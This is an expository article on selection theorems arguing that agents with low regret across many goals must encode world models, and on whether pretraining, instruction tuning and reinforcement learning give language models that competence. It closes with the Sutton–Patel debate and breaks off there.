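# Whether training a language model on text and tasks gives it competence across many goals

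## What the theorems require of an agent and what they conclude

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers usually train one in three stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or fixing a bug in a code repository, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. A training environment is a repository, website or simulated world in which a model acts and receives a score.

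Researchers disagree about how competent this training makes a model at goals beyond the text and tasks it contained, and about what such competence would imply. This follows an older disagreement about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that never learn an explicit representation of it. The opposing view is that flexible behaviour depends on a world model, meaning information from which one can predict what happens next in an environment after each possible action. Since 2024 several authors have proved selection theorems on this question. A selection theorem shows that any system that does well by some standard must have a certain internal structure, whatever its design or training. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was meant to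 be a result of this kind, but it establishes much less than its name suggests. If a language model meets the conditions of the newer theorems, it contains a world model, even if nobody meant to build one in. If it doesn't meet them, it may or may not contain one.

### One environment, many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, work with a simple kind of environment called a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of landing in each possible next state. These transition probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. The environment has no built-in reward, because the agent's goal will vary. They also assume that the number of states is finite, that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any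 other by some sequence of actions, and that it always sees which state it is in.

In these theorems, a world model is an estimate of every transition probability with a known limit on the error. Research on the internals of neural networks often uses the term in a weaker sense, to mean a representation of the present state alone. For example, a representation of where the pieces are on a game board would count, even though it is not enough by itself to predict what a move will lead to.

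The simplest goals specify some desired states and whether to reach them now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into harder goals in two ways. They can arrange sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. They can also include alternatives, so that achieving any one of them is enough. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A sensible robot looks for the engineer if the repair is likely to go wrong, and tries the repair if engineers are scarce.

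An agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1−δ) times the best possible agent's chance. The agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent is δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 10 times in 100, an agent that achieves it 9 times in 100 has a δ of only 0.1 on that goal. The definition places no conditions on rationality, beliefs, architecture or training, so the result applies to many kinds of system.

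### Reading transition probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof uses a procedure for querying the agent. Suppose an experimenter wants to learn how likely it is that pressing a button in a room opens a door. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. In the first, the agent steps left, then presses the button ten times, returning to the room after each press, and the door must open at most k times. In the second, the agent steps right and then follows the same routine, but the door must open more than k times. After the first step, both alternatives require the same actions, and the agent can always get back to the button because the goals have no deadline and every state is reachable. The only decision that matters is therefore which way to step first, and the sensible choice depends on how likely the button is to open the door.

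Suppose each press opens the door with probability 0.3. The number of openings in ten presses follows a binomial distribution, with a 0.38 chance of at most two openings and a 0.65 chance of at most three. A perfect agent will therefore step right, betting on "more than k", when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switch to stepping left once k reaches 3. The switch occurs at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average. From a switch at 3, the experimenter estimates the probability as (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. The estimate approaches 0.3 as the number of presses grows. By repeating the test for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can recover the whole table of transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

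An imperfect agent blurs the switching point without erasing it. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the example it could then switch at any k from 2 to 4, but no earlier and no later, so the estimate lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, to turn this blur into a general bound. Each attempt at the transition adds two sub-goals (get to the button and press it, then see the right outcome) and the first step adds one, so a goal with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate satisfies

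error ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

Some values show how the bound behaves:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 1001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Long goals that the agent often fails reveal the environment about as accurately as shorter goals that it nearly always achieves. On an either-or goal, one alternative always has at least an even chance, so the best agent succeeds at least half the time, and an agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed as rarely as one time in twenty. Yet at a depth of 1001, the error is still at most 0.071 for such an agent. With 500 attempts, the number of openings clusters tightly around its average, so an agent that bet on a threshold far from the average would hardly ever succeed. As long as δ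 is below 1, a great enough depth will bring the error below any chosen level.

The error bound is looser, relative to P, for rare events. When P is 0.01, an agent of depth 101 and failure rate δ of 0.1 may be off by 0.015, which is more than P itself, so it can treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the regret bound. At depth 1001, the permitted error falls to about half of P. Richens and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents with modest horizons need only a sparse model of the common transitions, while agents with higher success rates or longer horizons need a more detailed one. If P is exactly 0 or 1, the error bound is zero, because no agent with δ below 1 would choose an alternative that cannot happen.

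The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, an enormous set, but the proof uses only the either-or goals of the interrogation, about n of them for each transition. An agent therefore does not need to be good at everything for the theorem to apply. But few people would ever set these peculiar goals, and an agent could be useful across a wide range of ordinary work without anyone having checked whether it gets them right. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably work too, and leave finding them to future work.

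### Agents that look one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no information. This could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, which are competent only at goals decided by the agent's next step. The theorem shows that even if such an agent is optimal at all of these goals, its policy places no limit on any transition probability.

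To succeed at one-step goals, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome. This takes much less information than knowing each action's probability of success. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal, and the probability of a given outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. The same policy is optimal in all these environments, so an observer who sees only the policy cannot tell them apart. Myopic agents may still have world models, but their success at one-step goals gives no reason to suppose they do. The theorem matters for language models because pretraining scores each next-token prediction separately, although whether this makes the resulting model myopic in the relevant sense is disputed.

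### Testing the procedure on an agent that breaks the rules

Real agents seldom have a uniform failure rate. They do well on most goals of a given depth and fail a few completely, and a single complete failure raises δ to 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that violated the assumption of a uniform failure rate. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then applied a simplified version of the interrogation that used only the agents' choices.

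Every group of agents failed some goals completely, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and more so for agents with more experience. At the longest goal setting, the average error in a transition probability was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Longer goals helped little when the agents had learned little about the environment. Going from the shortest setting to the longest cut the error from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced agents, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced. Average error fell with goal depth at the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. In this environment, at least, low average regret was enough for an accurate model to be recovered from the agent.

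The experiment cannot settle whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one, because its agents learned an explicit model of the environment from their records and planned with it. The extraction procedure recovered that model from their behaviour, which is good evidence that the procedure works even when an agent's competence is uneven. The claim that competent agents have such a model still rests on the proof, which depends on its assumptions.

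### Coping with a changed environment

An earlier theorem concerns a different kind of generality. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the agent's objective fixed and changes the environment. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network specifies how often things occur together and also what follows from an intervention, in which someone changes a variable from outside the system.

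Richens and Everitt consider changes called local interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, adding a constant to a reading, or turning every yes into a no. Each changes one variable in a way that depends only on that variable's value. An intervention may also be a mixture, which applies one change with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain in the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy for those conditions. Because knowing about the change makes the task easier, an agent that had to detect the change itself would need at least the same knowledge.

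In almost all environments of this type, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its policy is enough to reconstruct the full causal network of everything that influences its utility. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. The proof again relies on a switching point. An experimenter varies the mixture of two interventions until the agent changes its decision. At that mixture the two decisions are equally good, which gives an equation in the unknown probabilities, and enough such equations determine the network. The exceptions to the theorem are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects how widely the outcome varies but never its average, and so never affects what the agent should do.

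Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, which changes what the symptoms indicate, and the doctor is not allowed to experiment to find out how. To keep making good decisions, on this ward and on others with other treatments, the doctor must know how the treatment acts on the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. An equally adaptable medical AI system would need the same knowledge. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under all these changes, and for any other objective defined on the same variables.

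The causal theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer interventions would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the whole network. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classification and forecasting, although they expect that it extends further. Next-token prediction in pretraining is such a task, since the document stays the same whatever the network predicts. Whether the theorem applies to pretraining therefore depends on whether the trained model keeps its regret low when the process that generates the text changes, which is still an open question.

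Coping with changes of this kind takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, as Richens and colleagues showed when they compared the two theorems. In a building where smoke sets off an alarm, an agent can plan for any goal if it knows, for every action, how likely each combination of smoke and alarm is at the next moment. But the same probabilities would also fit a building in which the alarm produced the smoke. If a technician disconnects the alarm, the agent must know which causes the other to predict what happens to the smoke, and it can't work that out from these probabilities. Both theorems are therefore consistent with an agent that is excellent at new goals in a familiar setting but fails once the setting changes.

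### Average performance, random choice and partial sight

Three assumptions of the theorem about many goals fit language models poorly. First, the theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is bounded on every goal, but language models do well on some tasks and fail similar ones. Second, it assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but language models usually sample their output at random. Third, it assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, but a language model receives only what reaches it as text or images. Several 2026 papers relax these assumptions, but their conclusions are weaker in important ways.

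*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three at once by treating each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the better alternative succeeds with probability ½ + m, the worse with probability ½ − m, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w. Its regret is then w × 4m/(1 + 2m). When the alternatives are nearly even, m is close to zero and the agent has almost no regret whichever it chooses. When they are far apart, regret is low only if w is small. For example, if the better alternative succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent that chooses the worse one a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.075. Low average regret over a collection of bets therefore means that the agent mostly chooses correctly when the alternatives are far apart, which requires it to carry information about which one is better.

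Nayebi uses this to derive a bound on the average error of the recovered transition probabilities in fully observed environments. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks with more attempts and a term proportional to the average regret, which does not. At one convenient setting of the proof's free parameter, and ignoring a small remainder, an average regret of 0.05 gives an error of at most about 0.25 with 100 attempts per goal and about 0.09 with 10,000. More attempts cannot bring this bound below 0.075. Under the worst-case theorem, by contrast, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. A limit on average regret allows an agent to know nothing about some share of the transitions, however long its goals are. The success rate of an agent with an uneven record therefore matters more than the worst-case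 formula suggests.

Nayebi also asks how much causal knowledge the recovered model contains. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the model can predict what will happen if the agent takes that action, but in general it can't determine what would have happened if the agent had taken a different one. For example, take two worlds, each with a hidden coin toss. In the first, the coin alone decides the outcome. In the second, the action decides whether heads counts as success or failure. Each action succeeds half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are identical. But after one action has succeeded, the other would also have succeeded in the first world and would have failed in the second.

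Partial observation makes the problem harder because, when several hidden states look alike, different worlds can produce the same visible behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. No observer could then recover the hidden transition probabilities from the agent's success. Nayebi therefore considers predictions about future observations instead of hidden states. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of observations that may follow, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will fall in that set. An agent with low average regret must again bet well on tests whose probabilities are far from one half, but its bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which every optimal bet is the same while the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, one must ask the agent to compare each test with lotteries of known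 odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15.

Another theorem shows that low regret rules out memories that merge situations in which the tests require different bets. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, as when two identical corridors lead to different rooms. An agent whose memory treats the two histories as one must bet wrongly in at least one of them, and its regret rises with the frequency of such pairs. Nayebi also derives consequences for special families of tasks. For example, mixtures of regimes, in which the right bet depends on which regime is in force, select for persistent internal variables that track the regime. In all these results, what the agent must know depends on the evaluation, and no theorem of this type implies that an agent must distinguish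 states that its goals never test.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, stays closer to the original proof. Querying the agent with goals still works for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent allowed a δ of one half could toss a fair coin on every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also reduces accuracy. At a depth of 101, with P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. Another result needs a narrower range of goals. It uses goals with just two alternatives, such as making a transition succeed several times in a row or fail several times in a row, instead of goals that allow every possible order of successes and failures. For deterministic agents with a δ below one half, these goals are enough, and the error shrinks faster as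 depth increases.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partially observed environments. This does not contradict Nayebi, because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Since the goals have no deadline, wandering at random is an optimal way to carry them out. The agent's only informed decision is its first step, for which it needs to know the transition probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes points out that the result would fail if the goals referred to observations, because in a world where all states look the same, an agent could be optimal and know nothing. A deadline might also make the result fail. The extension is valid, but it is a weak guide to systems that learn from observations, because it implies that the agent knows hidden probabilities it would have little means of learning from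 what it sees. Nayebi's version, which is built on predictions of what the agent will observe, fits a language model more naturally.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take another approach to partial observation (a POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process). They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so that an experimenter can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly from the same position. Any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a predictive model of its observations. Accepting a situation close to the intended one, instead of requiring an exact match, adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of trials. Optimality is a demanding assumption for a language model, whether it works in a simulated environment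 or deals with people. Resets are realistic in the simulated environment, where software can restore both the transcript and the machine, but much less so with people.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from uneven ability and does not assume one failure rate for all goals. It defines competence separately for each transition, using a set of goals that isolate it, and derives a separate limit on the error for each. It also emphasizes high success over short horizons rather than a loose failure rate over very long ones. Under this approach, an agent may have an accurate model of some parts of its environment and none that anyone can certify elsewhere. Khetarpal and colleagues also prove a theorem on partial models. Language models have uneven abilities, so a local guarantee is easier to establish for them than a single guarantee for everything.

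### Information in the policy, and the conditions for finding it

All these results concern information. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent's choices could work out the transition probabilities, and in that sense the policy contains a world model. They do not prove that the agent consults the model, plans with it or represents it in any recognisable form, and they say so. A very large table listing the correct first step for every either-or goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a careful planner would. Conversely, an agent may know its environment well but plan badly. Its regret would then be high, and someone examining its choices might miss knowledge that a study of its internal activity might find. In their one-page summary, *General agents need world models*, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to artificial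 general intelligence. The theorem supports this if "model-free" means lacking the information, but it does not rule out systems that never use a model for planning.

A language model would fall under the theorems if it met the following conditions.

- It succeeds at many different goals in the same environment, among them goals whose outcome turns on each transition that the world model is to include. Success on a narrower range of goals supports only a correspondingly partial model.
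- Its goals are deep. They consist of many sub-goals in order, and the agent cannot settle them with its next step. Skill at one-step goals, however complete, implies nothing about transition probabilities.
- Its regret is low relative to the best possible agent, either on every relevant goal or on average. Benchmark scores do not measure this directly, because they seldom show how well the best possible agent would do. If the model chooses at random, Cifuentes's version needs a failure rate below one half.
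- The goals belong to one stable environment, in which the transition probabilities stay fixed and the agent can recover from any state it enters. A thousand code repositories with one task apiece amount to a thousand environments with one goal each, except in so far as they share something, such as a programming language, that the tasks jointly test. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message, break the assumption that every state remains reachable.
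- For the causal result, it also keeps its regret low, without retraining, when someone changes the mechanisms of the environment, and it does so for a large set of such changes.

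## The case that training on text and tasks already covers many goals

Language models attempt almost any goal that a user can put into words, although nobody trained them on most of those goals individually. On one view, this breadth comes directly from the training and is enough for the theorems to apply to the models, at least roughly. The argument gets stronger with each stage of training.

### What each stage of training contributes

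Pretraining has a single objective but covers many different problems. To predict the next move in a chess record, a model must distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and good moves from bad ones. To predict a log of terminal commands, it must predict what a computer prints after a failed installation. Much of the training text also records people pursuing goals. Someone on a help forum describes a printer that won't connect, tries one remedy after another and reports what each one did. To predict the thread well, a model must predict which remedy a person with that goal would try next, given everything tried so far. In doing so, it acts as a goal-conditioned policy. On this view, pretraining teaches a large collection of such policies at once, and a prompt that states a goal selects a suitable one.

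Zhu (2026) puts this argument mathematically in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, representing a record as a goal g, an observation o₀, an action a₀, an observation o₁, and so on. A model that predicts the record piece by piece learns the probability of each piece given everything before it. When the next piece is an action, the model learns a policy, p(aₜ | hₜ, g), where hₜ is the history so far. When the next piece is an observation, it learns a world model, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g), which predicts what follows an action. One objective therefore trains both, with no need for separate networks. If a record gives the outcome before the action, as in a bug report that lists what is now fixed and then how, the same objective trains the model to infer actions from their results. Zhu adds that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the consequences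 of actions, especially after unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

The claim that pretraining teaches many tasks goes back to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. After training on millions of web pages, GPT-2 began to answer questions, translate and summarize without any training examples labelled for those tasks. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document, it scored 55 for overlap with the reference answers. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000 or more training examples. The result is good evidence that pretraining teaches a broad range of tasks, but it doesn't show that the model can work through a long sequence of sub-goals, because answering a question about a passage doesn't require one.

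A model trained by scoring each token separately need not be a myopic agent. The theorems concern what an agent does, however it was trained, and a person's next step often depends on where that person is heading. In the example of the button and the door, suppose the training text contained many records of a skilled agent facing the either-or goals, each stating the goal and then the agent's first step. A model that predicted these first steps accurately would have to switch from "right" to "left" at the same threshold as the agent. An experimenter could then infer the door's probability from the model's predictions, even though the model had learned one token at a time.

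How much this helps depends on how well the people in the text chose. Suppose the better alternative succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the people picked the worse one. A model that chose in the same proportions would have a regret of 0.15 on that goal.

Instruction tuning makes the goal explicit by pairing each request with a good response, so the model no longer has to work out from a web page what its author wanted. Richens and colleagues note that their class of goals includes instruction following. In one of their examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which they describe as a choice between two sequences of three sub-goals.

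Reinforcement-learning post-training comes closest to the theorems, because it scores whether the model achieved the goal. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward on a task is the probability of success. The theorems compare this probability with the best possible agent's. The best agent's probability doesn't change during training, so any rise in the model's average reward on a task lowers its regret, though the regret can still be high. Because the reward comes at the end, training also strengthens the early steps that made later success possible. A coding model, for example, may run hundreds of commands before the tests pass. Training of this kind is much harder to describe as myopic.

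### From varied tasks to untrained ones

Richens and colleagues use their theorem to explain emergent capabilities, which are abilities that large models develop without being trained for them. An agent that must lower its regret across varied training tasks has to learn an implicit world model. If that model is accurate, it contains enough information to find a good policy for any other well-defined objective in the same environment, with no further data. Training on some tasks could therefore produce competence at others. They say this supports an existing hypothesis about large models and offers a mechanism by which world models could emerge in training. They also suggest that developers could train general agents on any simple set of tasks that implies a world model.

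The proof needs only a set of simple goals, which is small compared with all possible goals but can still be large. Nayebi puts its size on the order of n|A||S|², where n is the number of attempts per goal, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, each transition has 51 thresholds to test, so the full set contains about 100,000 goals. Doubling the number of states would quadruple the number of goals.

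A real computer has far too many states for any training set to cover them all, so the argument must rely on regularities. For example, a command to delete a file does much the same thing in every folder, so a model that learned this would not need a separate test in each one. It is reasonable to expect language models to learn such regularities, but the theorem does not assume that they exist or guarantee that a model will learn them.

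The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with a world model will be competent at new tasks. A table of correct first steps satisfies the theorem but is useless for any goal that isn't in the table. To achieve a new goal, the agent must be able to plan with this information or store it in a form that its other behaviour can use. Richens and colleagues allow for this when they say that the knowledge is enough to generalize "in principle". A language model is too small to store a separate answer for every goal it meets, so it is more likely to learn shared knowledge than a table. This is a claim about how neural networks learn, though, and it needs its own evidence.

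One of the selection theorems concerns two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same set of tests. If neither agent's memory contains distinctions beyond those the tests require, their memories must be identical except for labelling. Nayebi sees this result as consistent with findings that current networks trained for more general tasks come to represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when their designs and types of data differ. Researchers have also found similarities between artificial networks and recordings from brains, including the brain's language areas.

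The pattern is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that its conditions hold. The findings show only partial similarity, whereas the theorem predicts an exact match, and two networks might also resemble each other because they learned from similar data. Nayebi's method would be a more direct test. It asks an agent to choose between a predicted event and lotteries with known odds. Nayebi suggests applying it to frontier agents in open-ended settings because it requires no assumptions about how the environment behaves. Low regret on these choices would show that a model's predictions were accurate for the events tested, regardless of how it was trained.

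### Partial world models

A language model might have an accurate model of some parts of an environment without meeting the conditions for a complete world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for this case. Its main example is a robot arm at a table. The arm's actions are abstract, such as picking up the orange block and placing it at a given position, and a ready-made controller handles the individual movements.

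An intent describes what should happen when the agent takes an abstract action in a given state. Formally, it is a probability distribution over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from the start of the abstract action to its end. The action satisfies the intent to degree ζ if the actual distribution of trajectories is within distance ζ of the intended one. An affordance is a pair of a state and an action where the action satisfies the intent to that degree. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room and would close on nothing.

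Some intents are useful whatever the task. A robot can pick up a visible red block with nothing on top of it, whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Khetarpal and colleagues call picking up the block a task-agnostic intent. Stacking the red block on a blue one is task-specific, because it makes sense only if the job calls for a stack. An affordance is robust across a distribution of tasks if, in a task drawn at random, the action is unlikely to miss its intent by more than a threshold ζ.

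Khetarpal and colleagues also relax the competence condition so that it no longer has to hold on every goal. The agent's probability of success may fall short of the best possible agent's by up to ζ, and with some small probability q the shortfall may be larger. The best possible agent has the same affordances, so a one-armed robot is compared with the best possible one-armed robot.

The theorem shows that the policy of any deterministic agent meeting this condition encodes a partial world model. The model gives the probability that each afforded action, taken in each state where it is afforded, leads to a given next state. The experimenter uses the same either-or goals as before. Because some of the agent's choices may now be wrong, the experimenter looks for the switching point that best fits all of them together. With m attempts per goal, the error has a characteristic size of

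φ = ½ √( (1+ζ) / (m(1−ζ)) ).

If q is below one half, the probability of an error much larger than φ falls exponentially as m increases. For example, if ζ is 0.1 and q is 0.05, φ is 0.078 with 50 attempts. The chance of overestimating a transition probability by more than 0.18 is then at most about 3 per cent, and the same limit applies to underestimates. With 500 attempts, the 3 per cent limit applies to errors of more than 0.035.

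The proof assumes that a failure on one goal is independent of the agent's performance on the others. This is a strong assumption for a language model, whose mistakes often share a cause. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, but the agent behaves as if the probability were 0.6. With 50 attempts per goal, it will choose wrongly at every threshold from 15 to 29. If it makes an error of this size on one transition in ten and is right about the rest, it fails only about 3 per cent of all the goals. Yet the experimenter will recover 0.6 for this door, however carefully they fit the switching point, because the mistakes come from one consistent misconception and don't cancel out as scattered mistakes would.

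Khetarpal and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about agents that achieve "language-conditioned intents", and as a formal answer to whether large models can serve as partial world models. Their proof expresses goals in formal logic and applies to any deterministic agent in a suitable environment, whether or not the agent uses language. It makes much the same assumptions about the environment as the original theorem, including full observation. Applying the theorem to a language model would require showing that the model meets the competence condition in such an environment, which they do not do.

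### Language models in the tabletop experiments

In the experiments, the language model is part of a search procedure. A second theorem explains why a partial model should help the search. If a task needs a particular sequence of L actions and there are N actions to choose from at each step, random search needs N^L attempts on average. Restricting the search to k useful actions cuts this to k^L. If N is 100, k is 10 and L is 5, the average falls from ten billion attempts to 100,000.

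But if the restricted set leaves out an action that the task needs, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability and adapt it to the task. This adaptive search needs at most e(2L+3) times as many attempts as a search with the best fixed probability. In the example, that factor is about 35, so the adaptive search would need at most about 3.5 million attempts.

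They tested the idea in a simulator where a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A pretrained language model received a text description of the table and four worked examples, and predicted the state that would follow an action. In the full-model version, the search could try any action. In the partial-model version, the language model first listed the actions possible under a few written rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and the search considered only those. In a third version, a program supplied the correct list. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the researchers averaged the results over four runs. The results with three blocks were as follows.

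| Version | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model with correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The full-model search never reached a rewarding state within its budget, while the partial-model search usually needed fewer than four simulations, though it called the language model slightly more often. When the researchers added blocks and kept the same rules, the partial model still earned more reward in the simulator than the full model, with 1.56 against 0.79 for five blocks and 0.21 against −0.84 for seven. These averages are uncertain because there were only four runs, and the partial model's reward with seven blocks had a standard deviation of 0.62.

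These results show that a language model can usefully narrow a search. They are weaker evidence on whether its training gave it an accurate model of the afforded actions, because the partial version changed both which actions the search tried and which outcomes the language model had to predict. Researchers also wrote the rules that defined the affordances. In a separate test with three blocks, they replaced the language model with a perfect simulator and varied the accuracy of the list of possible actions. The search failed badly when the list was inaccurate, even though every prediction was correct. None of the experiments used the either-or goals to recover transition probabilities from the language model's own choices, so they illustrate that partial models are useful but don't test the theorem.

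### How the theorem appears in later work

Developers of language-model agents have begun to cite the original theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and cites Cifuentes for the extension to partial observation and random choice. The Qwen Team train language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including a terminal, a search engine and an Android phone. The models learn from more than ten million records of interaction to predict what the environment will return after each action.

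The theorem shows that competence implies a world model. The Qwen Team instead train a world model explicitly and then test whether it produces better agents. They compare the models' predictions with real outputs and measure agents' success on benchmarks. They do not compare an agent with the best possible one across a family of goals in a single environment, or recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Their experiments can show that a world model is accurate or useful, but they do not show that the models meet the theorem's conditions.

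The Qwen Team also cite Richens and colleagues for the claim that an agent able to predict how its environment will respond before it acts can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. This is true of an ideal agent, which can ignore a prediction that doesn't help, but a real agent may trust a wrong prediction and do worse. The claim is also about the benefit of having a world model, whereas the theorem is about what an agent must already know if it performs well.

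The Qwen Team's reason for building these models also counts somewhat against the view that ordinary training is enough. They argue that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions, and that world modelling is a crucial missing piece. If existing agents had low regret on deep goals throughout these environments, the theorem would imply that they already contained accurate world models. The need for explicit training in prediction suggests that their competence is more uneven than that, or that they have knowledge they do not use well when they act.

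## The case that predicting text is not achieving goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, thinks that pretraining can't teach a model to pursue many goals because it doesn't give the model any goal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged this view in an interview with him, *Richard Sutton* (2025). The dispute matters for the selection theorems because the theorems assume an agent that succeeds at goals.

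### No goal, no right answer

Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as a language model's goal, Sutton replied that a goal must concern the outside world, and that predicting tokens neither changes that world nor influences which tokens arrive.

In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can try an action and find out whether it was right. A model that learns from text sees a situation and what a person did in it. Sutton argues that nothing in this training defines what would have been better or worse to do, so there is no right thing to say. He concludes that text can't supply prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth that the learner can later check, and he sees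 no such truth in this kind of training.

He also denies that language models have world models. In his view, they mimic what people say, and although people have models of the world, a language model can predict only what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton accepted that the model would answer well, but he didn't count this as a real prediction, because the model doesn't adjust when events prove it wrong. Patel then pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem often abandons a failing approach and starts again. This adjustment lasts only as long as the text in front of the model, because the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change.

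Sutton is right that pretraining doesn't reward a model for changing anything, but the theorem about many goals doesn't require an agent to change its environment. Richens and colleagues allow goals that include the agent's own actions as well as the states that follow. For example, an agent watching the weather could say "dry" now and succeed if rain follows at most three of the next ten cloudy days, or say "wet" and succeed if it follows more than three. To choose well whatever threshold replaces three, the agent must know how often rain follows a cloudy day, even though it can't influence the rain. A model's lack of influence over the text in pretraining therefore doesn't rule out applying the theorem, and it matters less than the number of steps in the goals.

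### An episode one token long

Patel's main reply came a few days after the interview in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), which argued that imitation learning is reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. The model guesses the next token, receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted, and the episode ends. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would then differ in episode length, with no sharp line between them.

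On this reply, pretraining has a goal, but one of depth 1, and at that depth even a perfect myopic agent's choices place no limit on the transition probabilities. A model that guesses tokens would reveal slightly more than such an agent, because its reward depends on whether the guess matches. If a text has reached the words "the coin came up", the best guess is "heads" whether heads follows 51 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so the guess shows which word is more likely but not by how much.

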